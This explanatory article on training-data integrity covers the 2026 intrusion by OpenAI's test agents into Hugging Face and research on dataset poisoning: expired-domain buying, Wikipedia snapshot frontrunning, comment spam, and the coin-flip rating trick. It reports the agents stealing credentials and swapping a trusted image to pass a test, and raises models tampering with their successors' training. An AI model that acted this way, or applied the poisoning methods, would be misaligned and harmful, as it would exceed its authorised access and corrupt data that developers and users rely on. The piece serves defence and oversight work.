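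Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with datasets, but it made a stronger claim about its software, saying that its container images and published packages were "verified clean." The July 16 notice doesn't explain how the company verified them. The usual method is to compare each file with a digest recorded when it was built. A company can do this for its own releases because it knows what they should contain, but it doesn't know what a dataset should contain when someone else uploaded it and may revise it at any time.

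A matching digest rules out a substitution made after the build, but not a build from altered source code. If somebody had merged the agents' July 13 change, the next release would have contained it and still had a valid digest. The check on packages is only as reliable as the check on the source code, unless the company also has signed records of each step in between.

Digests also protect only those who use them. Starting on July 9, an agent tampered with OpenAI's shared package cache so that a request for a trusted test image by name could return the agent's version. A request that specified the image's digest would have exposed the swap. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other job had run the image. In the agents' files, the SC Media researchers also found traces of a change to a container image, but they couldn't determine its purpose. Hugging Face found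 that no unauthorized image shipped, which is consistent with such a change but doesn't explain it.

The agents also reached one of Hugging Face's internal databases. According to Dubach, the company found no bulk extraction from it and no writes from the machines it examined. If the database logged every write, this rules out changes made from those machines, but not writes made from elsewhere with a copied password. That was a real possibility because the agents had used stolen credentials to join an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network, and the files in the public repositories included a database credential with no expiry date. Searching the log for every write made with a stolen credential, from any machine, would cover most of those cases. The search is worthwhile even if the database holds no training data, because where a database stores access rights, changing one row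 can give an intruder write permission, just as changing an access list could in Biba's example.

Hugging Face's controls also denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. Each denial is only indirect evidence about tampering, because it shows only that the agents didn't get a particular key at that moment and so couldn't use it to write. The agents did read one secret object that contained 136 keys. Those keys are more useful to an investigator than the denials, because the investigator can list everything the keys could change and check it.

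The last source of evidence is the record of the agents' actions, which Hugging Face assembled from its own logs and from agent logs it recovered on an outside machine. This record can reveal a write that the company would otherwise have missed, and it often shows what the agent was trying to do. On its own, though, it cannot rule out a write, because it covers only the actions "that we were able to recover," as Hugging Face puts it in the summary that Schneier quotes. The company also used a language model to analyze the log and separate real damage from decoy activity. That took hours instead of days, but the July 16 notice includes no estimate of how often the model was wrong.

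The agents' logs also wouldn't show writes made by anyone else. The two public repositories contained working credentials, including platform tokens, throughout the campaign, so anyone who saw them could have copied a token and used it to make changes. The researchers don't report that anyone did.

The agents' apparent motive also makes tampering less likely. Both companies believe the agents were looking for test solutions, and altering a popular dataset wouldn't have helped them find any. However, the agent that replaced the image in OpenAI's cache had the same aim, and did so to try to run its own code on the machine it had been told to attack. The agents changed trusted files when doing so helped with the test, so their motive is only weak evidence that they didn't alter other files they could change.

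### How the public accounts changed

On July 16, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in and was still assessing whether they had reached customers' data. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests four days later. The finding that nobody had tampered with public datasets therefore predates any help from OpenAI, which ran the agents. Hugging Face's longer account of July 27, which Schneier quotes extensively, added that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

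Several details changed later:

- Hugging Face first implied that the five datasets contained answers to the test. On July 30 it said only that their names and files suggested a connection to the test's problems and solutions.
- It corrected the length of the campaign to about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside its own infrastructure.
- It clarified that the people who maintain ExploitGym, the benchmark on which OpenAI based the test, had no part in running it. An unknown third party had set up the outside machine that the agents took over.
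- In July 16's version, both weaknesses in the dataset pipeline let the agents run code. According to the security company Elastic, the July 27 account clarified that one of them exposed local files and the other ran code.

The first three corrections come from Dubach, who regards dated corrections as a sign of honest reporting. The news site breached.company (2026) also had to correct its own coverage, which had described a single agent working over one weekend.

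None of these changes contradicts the finding on tampering. But the known extent of the intrusion grew after July 16, and investigators can check for altered files only in the places they know to search. OpenAI's account of the modified source repository, for example, appeared six weeks after the intrusion.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together, which is useful for understanding the attack, but it isn't an audit of Hugging Face's datasets.

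### Comparing files with a copy from before

A host could come closer to proving that nothing changed if it saved a list of every file's digest each night in a separate system that no production credential can reach. After an intrusion, it could recompute the digests and compare them with the last list from before the intruder arrived.

Suppose the host has a million files and 970,000 of them match. Those files are unchanged, regardless of the intruder's access or motives or any missing logs. The other 30,000 need an explanation. Any that changed without a commit are cause for immediate alarm. For the rest, the host looks up which token made each commit. If 60 commits used tokens known to have leaked, the host can restore the earlier versions and ask the 60 owners whether they made the changes. Some doubt remains about the other commits, since a token may have leaked without anyone noticing.

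The period to check for altered data differs for each token, running from the earliest date someone could have copied it to the date it was revoked. Hugging Face ended the agents' access to its infrastructure on July 13, but a leaked user token works until somebody revokes it. On July 20, OpenAI was still finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, although Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Earlier, on May 26, OpenAI's agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens during unrelated work and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the July intrusion, but a check that starts in July would miss anything those agents changed in May.

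Recomputing the digests of everything on a site as large as Hugging Face would take a lot of computing. A host could start with the most popular datasets, where tampering would do the most harm. These are also the easiest for outsiders to check, because many people have older copies. A developer who downloaded a dataset in June can compare its digest with the current version's without relying on Hugging Face's logs. Comparing digests can't detect poison that was already in the older version.

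Hugging Face advised its users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* describes a record of members' actions, such as changes to membership and repository settings, with the person, time, location and anonymized network address for each. This record is available to organizations on the Team and Enterprise plans, so someone who maintains a popular dataset from a free personal account has to rely on the commit history.

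## Training data that the public can edit

Hugging Face can compare a dataset with an earlier copy because it stores the files. Many of the largest image datasets, however, are lists of web addresses rather than image files. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption from the page where the image appeared. To train on it, a developer runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever is there that day. The maintainers leave the images out because storing them is expensive and redistributing them can raise privacy and copyright problems.

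Most research on poisoning had assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked how an outsider with no special access could change it. They found two methods that do not involve breaking into a computer, one for lists of web addresses and one for scheduled copies of Wikipedia.

### Buying the addresses on a list

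If the owner of a domain name such as example.com stops paying to renew it, anyone can register the name and choose what appears at every address under it. An image list therefore gives write access to whoever owns each address on the day of the download. The maintainer can stop strangers from editing the list but can't control who buys the domains on it. Carlini's team called this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different things at the same address.

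To measure how much was for sale, the team used two data centers to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked whether a registrar was selling it. They assumed an attacker would first buy the domains with the most images per dollar. The table gives results for five of the datasets, and the last two columns are minimums.

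| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older lists of image addresses generally have more expired domains, but a new list can have many too. COYO-700M's maintainers spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and on the day they released the list, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images.

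The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands, so the team also measured how often such downloads occur. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of that dataset's addresses on their domains, including some on each of the six, and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

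A domain's new owner can change a picture but not the caption in the list. To test whether that is enough, the team searched LAION-400M for captions that already contained a chosen word, such as "apple," and whose images were on domains for sale. For each of ten words, they replaced 1,000 of those images with one unrelated picture in their own copy of the dataset. An image-recognition model trained on that copy then labeled six of the ten pictures with the chosen word. A similar attempt to make a safety filter flag ten harmless pictures as unsafe worked on nine. Each attempt changed only 0.00025 percent of the images. Ten attempts of each kind in a single training run can't establish a precise success rate, but they show that an attacker can work with existing captions.

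The researchers did not poison anyone's data. Their domains returned a "not found" error for every image request, which causes download tools to skip the image. On each domain's home page, the researchers explained the study and offered to give the domain back to its former owner.

The researchers also looked for earlier attackers by searching for domains that had new owners and different images. CC3M had one such domain, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but this is weaker evidence because they examined only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with at least one changed image.

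### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit and relies on volunteers to undo bad edits, often within minutes. It doesn't allow developers to crawl the live site, so they download a snapshot instead. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots, Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, made them on the 1st and 20th of each month. If an attacker's edit is on the page when the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if volunteers later undo it on the live page. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning.

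The attacker needs to know when the program will reach a particular article. Copying the English Wikipedia took nearly a day, but the program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, and Wikimedia published its start time. That gives a simple prediction:

copy time ≈ start of this snapshot + (last copy time − start of last snapshot)

Suppose the last snapshot started at midnight and copied the article on aspirin at 9:40 a.m. If the next one starts at 1:00 a.m., the attacker should expect it to copy that article at about 10:40. Wikimedia doesn't publish the copy time of each article, so the team worked it out by checking which edits in the public edit history were included in the last snapshot. Most of their predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes.

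A malicious edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer undoes it first. To estimate the second risk, the researchers searched 18 months of edits for comments containing words such as "revert," assuming that each of these edits undid the one just before it. About 32 percent of the undone edits had lasted more than an hour. Using the best lead time for an attacker and cautious assumptions about when the program copies each article, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get a malicious edit into the snapshot for 6.5 percent of articles.

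The 6.5 percent figure is more useful as a rough chance that one well-timed edit to a typical article would get through, and an attacker interested in a single article can keep trying. Carlini's team made no edits, because they thought testing the attack on the live site would be unethical, and they expected bans and edit limits to keep anyone from poisoning 6.5 percent of Wikipedia. Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued jointly with American, British and New Zealand agencies nonetheless treats the study as having demonstrated that attackers could poison as much as that.

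Smaller Wikipedias are often more exposed. Of the 35 other languages the team studied, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the median estimate was 8.2 percent. The program copies a small Wikipedia quickly, so its timing is easier to predict. Datasets in these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because less other text is available.

### Digests, delays and trusted copies

To defend against split-view poisoning, the maintainer computes a digest of each image when first collecting it and publishes the digest next to the image's address. The download program computes the digest of whatever it receives and discards the image if that digest differs from the published one. This stops the attack completely for any image that was clean at collection. The digest has to date from the first visit, as COYO-700M shows, because a maintainer who computed the digests on release day could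 have fingerprinted an attacker's images.

The method also rejects every harmless change, such as a website shrinking its pictures to load faster. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M images from 2018 with a download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their digests. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Nearly all of those changes were probably harmless, since the team's search for attackers in CC3M had found only the speculator. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture is resized, would keep more of the images. COYO-700M uses one, but an attacker can alter a malicious picture until its perceptual hash matches.

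After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six of the datasets, including CC3M, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, began to publish SHA-256 digests. The team also added an option to check the digests to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains. The digests are optional for LAION-400M because, the team writes, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one."

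PubFig and another old dataset, FaceScrub, already had digests, but most download programs ignored them. The team examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and in each case found only one that could check the digests.

Reviewers at the security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini's team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more had been released without digests since they first posted their paper. The reviewers were right that the attack doesn't defeat any established defense. But the CC3M comparison suggests that maintainers had a practical reason to omit digests, so the problem is unlikely to disappear just because a fix exists.

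A trusted copy avoids the loss of harmless images. If the maintainer stores the images and everyone downloads them from there, changes at the original addresses don't affect the dataset. But the maintainer then has to pay for storage, several hundred terabytes for a list of five billion images, and deal with the legal problems that led to publishing a list instead of the images. A developer can more easily keep a private copy of what it downloaded and reuse it for later models.

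For Wikipedia, the team proposed two changes. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so if the copying took 24 hours, a single edit at a random time would miss the snapshot in about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90 percent

of cases. An attacker with many accounts could keep restoring the edit, which would weaken this protection.

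The other change is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Volunteers undid about 50 percent of the bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so waiting a day would cut the number that get through by four-fifths. Only trusted moderators' corrections should count, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. The delay is a minor drawback, but it doesn't stop edits too subtle for anyone to notice, and the percentages leave out edits that nobody ever undid. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikimedia adopted either change.

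The 2025 government guidance recommends digests, random order and waiting periods. For ordinary crawled pages, which have no trusted original to compare with, it suggests accepting a claim only if it appears on many websites. It also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, but experiments by Souly and colleagues undercut that advice five months later.

### Comments on other people's websites

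Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of a modern training dataset, but attackers can also add text to other people's websites by posting comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such comments would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. They replaced those comments with planted text in their own copies of the pages, then ran these copies through the filters that produced Dolma 3, an openly documented dataset.

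The program that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. The filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5 percent of the pages that were left. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent. At that rate, placing the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible for a program that posts comments automatically. But most of those attempts would fail simply because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, assuming that every comment appeared and the crawler came back to collect it.

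That assumption is generous, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming them, and their scan could not detect spam protection that runs on a site's own server. They did confirm that WordPress, the software behind 85 percent of the pages with comments, accepted anonymous comments from a program when they installed it with default settings. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. Using the same method, they found that advertisements are a poor way to get text into Common Crawl, because its crawler saves each page before the advertisements load.

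Poisoned text that gets into the dataset may not have a lasting effect on the model. The team trained small models on text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When poisoned text made up 0.1 percent of the training text, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's company 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to under 3. There is therefore much stronger evidence that comments can reach a training dataset than that they would change a finished assistant.

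The study also shows a weakness in the advice to trust what many websites agree on. A program can create that agreement by posting the same claim under thousands of articles. Counting websites helps only if the developer can tell a site's own text from its visitors' comments, and the filters Graf and colleagues studied do not separate the two.

### Ratings from users

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and their developers periodically train on the ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed how a user can get text of their choice into this training data, even though ratings, unlike comments, apply only to what the model wrote. The user asks the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences. In one example, the model should reply that a "wag" is an African jungle animal that likes apples if the coin lands heads, and that it is not a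 recognized species if the coin lands tails. The user gives the false sentence a thumbs-up whenever it comes up, and gives the other a thumbs-down.

The model is a confused deputy here. The user has no right to write training examples, but the model writes the sentence the user wants and the user's rating turns it into an example. The coin flip is there because training on ratings makes an upvoted answer more likely. That changes little if the model would always have given the answer, and the user can't upvote an answer the model never gives.

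Hillel and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary public dataset. They then asked it questions without the coin flip. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about wags, it picked the false one 51 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. Adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of the coin-flip request raised this to 65 percent. For false financial news, such as a 9 percent fall in the stock market, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 percent. The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed.

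Ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' findings on other kinds of training. However, a popular chatbot could easily collect far more honest ratings for each malicious one than the 100 tested here.

The results were much weaker when the model answered in its own words, as it would for real users. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, it went back to its normal answers about wags and financial news. When half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, a larger share of a company's ratings than any ordinary user could supply, it gave false answers 16 percent of the time.

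Insecure code was the exception. The researchers upvoted programs that skip the check on a website's identity, which lets an eavesdropper pose as the site. With only 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code with this flaw in 60 percent of its open-ended answers. The researchers suggest that strengthening a behavior the model already shows is easier than making it contradict facts it has learned. This makes the code result the most worrying, since the flaw is a single setting that many programmers would overlook.

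Hillel and colleagues built the ratings themselves and assumed that the developer would train on them without screening. They did not attack a live service. GPT-5 gave the planted answer to the coin-flip request 43 percent of the time, so a more capable model will also write the sentence, but they couldn't test whether its developer would use the rating in training. A second common training method gave much lower rates, 11 percent for multiple choice and 5 percent for open answers. The researchers call this comparable to their main results, but the difference suggests that the choice of method matters.

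### Deciding what to admit

A developer can choose what enters its dataset, but not who buys a domain, edits Wikipedia, comments on a blog or rates an answer. It can set rules based on how the text arrived, even though no procedure can validate a web page as Clark and Wilson wanted.

Suppose a lab puts everything it collects in a holding area, and only one service account, dataset-admit, may copy material from there into the training dataset. For each item, the program records the address, the time of collection, the digest and whether the text came from the page itself or from a comment. It then applies a different rule to each source:

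- For images from a list, it accepts a file that matches the maintainer's digest. It sets aside the others for a closer check, starting with those on domains that have changed owners.
- For Wikipedia, it waits a week after each snapshot and looks at the public edit history. If a trusted moderator has since undone the edit that the snapshot captured, it uses the corrected article. The lab can do this without any change by Wikimedia.
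- For crawled pages, it removes comments or filters them separately, as Graf and colleagues suggest. It also compares each page with an earlier crawl and treats new comments as riskier than old ones.
- For ratings, it limits how many each account can contribute on one subject and leaves out any answer whose wording the user dictated.

Under the 2025 government guidance, user feedback needs the same security standards as other training data. The last rule is one way to apply those standards, and it would catch the coin-flip request as Hillel and colleagues wrote it. An attacker could respond by opening more accounts and wording the request less obviously.

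These rules also exclude useful material. Comments under a programming tutorial often correct mistakes in it, so a lab that removes the comments trains on the mistakes without the corrections. The rule about dictated wording would exclude many honest ratings, because people who ask a chatbot to translate or proofread a letter supply most of the wording themselves.

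## A proposal for protecting training data inside an AI developer

Data that passes a lab's admission rules may wait in storage for months before a training run, and people and programs inside the lab can still change it during that time. *AI Integrity*, which Banerjee and Aarne wrote for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes a plan for controlling those changes. The plan covers only "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, because Banerjee and Aarne want to spare smaller projects the cost.

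### Who might tamper with the data

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have large budgets, knowledge of unpublished software flaws and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. The risk of being identified restrains them somewhat, since an attack on an American company could bring retaliation.

The next threat is insiders, who already have access and know which systems nobody watches. A foreign intelligence service can also recruit one. The report singles out executives, who can often override security rules and explain unusual access as a business need. It also mentions junior engineers, who handle the data every day and attract less attention.

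The plan also guards against the lab's own AI. A model with goals its developer didn't intend might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably can't do this but may be able to in the near future. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted image in the company's own package cache, though apparently to pass a test rather than to influence a successor.

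Terrorist groups might try crude poisoning of public datasets. Ordinary criminals are not on the list because theft and ransom pay better. Someone could poison a model that hedge funds use, making it favor certain shares, and buy those shares before the funds do, but Banerjee and Aarne think this would be too unreliable to be worth the effort.

Under the proposal, NIST, the US standards agency, would write voluntary standards at three levels. Defenses at the lowest level should withstand about ten experienced attackers with up to $1 million. Those at the middle level should withstand about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and those at the highest, 1,000 people working for several years with close to $1 billion. Defenses at the upper two levels need more research before anyone can build them.

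The report's main real-world example needed no inside access. According to the report, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from it to drop its safety rules. In an earlier post, Banerjee instead wrote that xAI's Grok 4 had trained on so many of Pliny's public posts that typing "!Pliny" was enough to disable its safeguards. Banerjee described this as an accident and knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories. In both accounts, the text came in through the ordinary web crawl, so controls on a lab's own storage would not have helped.

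Inside access matters most in the later stages of training, because most of the data used then is private. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than web text because companies expect attacks to come from outside. An insider can also read the company's filters and write examples that pass them.

### Six measures for stored data

The plan doesn't match each of its storage measures to an attack, so a hypothetical case may help. A lab has 400,000 approved fine-tuning examples. Dana, an engineer on the speech team, wants to add 250 more that teach the model to write insecure code for certain customers.

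The first measure limits who can write to the training data. Only the lab's admission program and two data engineers have write permission, so Dana has to steal an account or persuade someone to help her. A foreign spy has to do the same, and only three accounts are worth stealing instead of several hundred.

Write-once storage, often called WORM for "write once, read many," accepts new files but prevents existing ones from being changed or deleted, either permanently or until a set date. An attacker who steals a data engineer's password therefore cannot alter the approved examples, but can still upload a new file, or a complete new version of the dataset, and try to get the next training run to use it. To prevent this, the training job should load only files whose digests are on an approved list. The lab also has to restrict who can shorten the retention period or replace the disks.

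Write-once storage can also help a lab find backdoors after training. A poisoned dataset normally contains the trigger for its backdoor, so Banerjee suggests running the whole dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehavior. This works only if the stored data is exactly what the model trained on, because an attacker could otherwise remove the trigger after training. The test would be expensive, and the lab might need to know what kind of misbehavior to look for.

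Multi-party authorization guards against Dana's new file by requiring a second data engineer at the lab to approve each addition, so one stolen password is no longer enough to add a file. Clark and Wilson's separation of duty applied the same idea to invoices. Multi-party authorization fails if two employees cooperate, if Dana has both passwords, or if the second engineer approves without reading the file. It also offers little protection against an executive who can tell both engineers what to do.

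Keeping copies of the dataset in separate places protects against destruction. If Dana can't poison the dataset, she might try to wipe the disks, and the lab would then restore the data from a copy. A copy also gives the lab a clean version to return to after tampering. However, a program that updates every copy each night would spread a poisoned version to all of them. At least one copy should require different credentials and keep its older versions.

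Periodic re-hashing repeats the digest comparison on a schedule, which catches changes that bypass the storage software, such as an administrator swapping a disk. But if the lab checks every Sunday, someone could alter a file on Monday, let a training run read it on Wednesday and restore the original on Friday. Checking the data when the training job loads it would catch this.

The sixth measure is a log of every transformation. Before training, programs remove duplicates, filter the examples and convert them to another format. Each step produces new files with new digests, so re-hashing can't distinguish a legitimate step from tampering. The log records which program ran, its version, its input and its output. Suppose a program that removes duplicates should turn 400,000 examples into 391,200, and Dana edits it so that it also inserts her 250. The output now has 391,450 examples, and the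 log shows that the program's version changed the day before. An investigator who checks the log will find her change, but the log doesn't prevent it. If Dana had instead replaced 250 good examples, the total would have stayed the same and only the new version number would have revealed the change.

Dana could attack the filter instead of the dataset. Banerjee and Aarne want two people to approve every change to a filter and different teams to build different parts of it, so that nobody knows how to get past the whole filter. They acknowledge that splitting the work could produce worse filters and give more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

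They also recommend canary testing, in which the lab tests the filter with examples it should reject. If a filter normally rejects 97 of 100 test examples and one night rejects only 60, somebody may have weakened it. The lab has to keep track of its test examples and remove any that get through.

### What remains unsolved

If filters worked well enough, a lab would have less need to control writes. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters that trains on 100 trillion tokens, and assume that 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, would be enough to plant a backdoor. If the filter removes 99.9 percent of poisoned text, the attacker has to supply

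287,000 ÷ 0.001 = 287 million tokens

which is only 0.00029 percent of the dataset. If the filter removes 99 percent, 29 million tokens will do.

The main weakness of this calculation is that it applies the 250-document figure to their model, which is almost 400 times the size of the largest one in the experiment that produced the figure. In other respects, the calculation favors the defender, because it assumes that the filter catches the attacker's documents at its average rate and never rejects good text. An attacker who has studied the filter would get more documents past it. At this scale, a filter that rejected 1 percent of good text would throw away about a trillion tokens.

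By the same calculation, an insider who adds poisoned documents after the filter has run needs only 250 instead of 250,000, because nothing then removes them.

Some poisoned data contains nothing that a filter could detect. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on the behavior of the good Terminator from the second Terminator film. When they told the model the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor, because the model learned both the trigger and the bad behavior by generalizing from data that contained neither. Running the dataset through the finished model would not reveal such a backdoor either, since the dataset does not contain the trigger.

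Banerjee and Aarne know of no method for detecting this kind of poison. They think it is easier to find the examples responsible for a bad behavior once the lab knows what the behavior is. There may be only a few behaviors dangerous enough to search for.

Checking the model during training is also difficult. A finished model has a fixed digest, but training changes the parameters constantly, so there is nothing stable to compare them with. A lab could save the parameters, the data and the random settings at every step, but this would take an enormous amount of storage. It could instead repeat the training run and compare the results, but two runs of the same code on the same data usually end slightly differently.

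An outside supplier such as Scale AI also has no good way to prove that nobody tampered with the data it delivers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest auditable records of everyone who has handled the data, but say the methods still need research.

The plan's most immediate problem is that many of its measures slow engineers down, which Banerjee and Aarne think is why companies avoid them. They report no trial of the whole scheme. They propose that the government pay expert teams to attack it on copies of training systems, because an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars. Until somebody runs such a test, the case for the plan depends on how each measure has worked in ordinary computer security.

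### Government guidance, OWASP and European law

The May 2025 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies overlaps with much of this plan and is more specific about signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check, so it shows who approved a file and that the file hasn't changed. The agencies want the original dataset to carry a signature and whoever changes it later to sign the change. If a program crops an image and the lab keeps the result, the lab should add the cropped version as a new entry next to the original.

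When a training run opens the database, it should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the lab should stop the run and audit the whole database. The check would defeat the Monday-to-Friday trick, as long as the certificate covers the files themselves.

The agencies recommend an append-only database "where feasible," because an organization may need to delete old material. If privacy law gives a person the right to have their data erased, permanent write-once storage makes it impossible to comply, so a retention period with an end date is more practical. The guidance doesn't require a second person to approve changes, so a data engineer with a valid key could sign 250 poisoned examples, although the record would correctly show who signed them.

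*Development-time threats*, part of a free security guide from the nonprofit OWASP, recommends dividing development into areas with different access rights. For example, engineers who build applications may need to read training data but not change it. The training area should be separate so that a break-in elsewhere doesn't reach it. For AI agents, the guide recommends that different people write, review and deploy changes to the material that shapes an agent's behavior, including the human ratings used in training, which comes close to multi-party authorization. OWASP applies the same controls to retrieval corpora because they, like training data, control what the model does.

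All of this advice is voluntary. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but it covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires the company that supplies such a system to take measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data. That company may not be the lab that trained the model. The article doesn't prescribe any particular control, such as write-once storage or a second approver.

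The article's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July delayed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027, for systems with listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

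### When the writers are AI agents

The government guidance assumes a person makes each change, and OWASP suggests watching for changes outside office hours. Neither fits a lab where AI agents do much of the work and run at all hours.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is the share of lines added to production software that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It misses some of Claude's lines, and the remaining lines include some that other programs generated automatically. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality. But every line needs review, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck.

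These figures describe code in general. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the code that collects and filters its training data comes from Claude, or how often agents write to that data directly.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* summarizes a September 2026 post in which Anthropic said about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further review, and about 50 of those go to a person.

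Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which roughly one in every one to two million reaches a person through this process. All of these numbers come from Anthropic. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor often misses it when they do.

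Agents are also working longer without pausing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest sessions of its coding agent rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. An agent that adds one example a minute could add 45 before anyone has a natural point to review them.

Agents also make identity harder to record. If an agent uses Dana's account, the log attributes its writes to her. A signature from her key shows only that something with access to the key approved the change. Each agent should therefore have its own service account, and the log should name the agent, the model it runs on and the person who assigned the task.

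### How many reviewers a lab would need

Multi-party authorization takes people's time, and the amount is easy to estimate:

reviewers = (writes per day × share flagged × minutes per review × approvers) ÷ minutes each reviewer has per day

The table uses invented numbers. A lab has 300 agents that each write to training data 40 times a day, for a total of 12,000 writes. Two people must approve each flagged write, each approval takes five minutes, and a reviewer can spend six hours a day on this work.

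| Share flagged | Writes reviewed per day | Hours of review per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12,000 | 2,000 | 334 |
| 2% | 240 | 40 | 7 |
| 0.2% | 24 | 4 | 2 |

The work in the last row is less than one person's job, but the rule still requires two people. The row's flagging rate is the upper end of the range that Business Today gives for Anthropic's transcripts, which the company's system flags for a different purpose.

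Few labs would hire 334 people to approve data, and those reviewers would soon approve writes out of habit, because each would see 72 a day and nearly all would be harmless. Seven reviewers is realistic, but then the result depends on how the lab chooses the 2 percent of writes they review. A monitor that flags suspicious writes will miss poison that looks ordinary.

A random sample doesn't have this weakness. If an attacker spreads 250 poisoned examples over 250 writes, the chance that a 2 percent sample includes at least one of them is

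1 − 0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 99 percent

With a 0.2 percent sample, the chance falls to 39 percent. But if the attacker puts all 250 into a single write, the chance is only 2 percent with the larger sample and 0.2 percent with the smaller one. Even if that write is sampled, a reviewer with five minutes can't read a file of several thousand examples, and may not recognize a poisoned one. The lab could limit the size of each write, which would help the reviewers but increase the number of writes.

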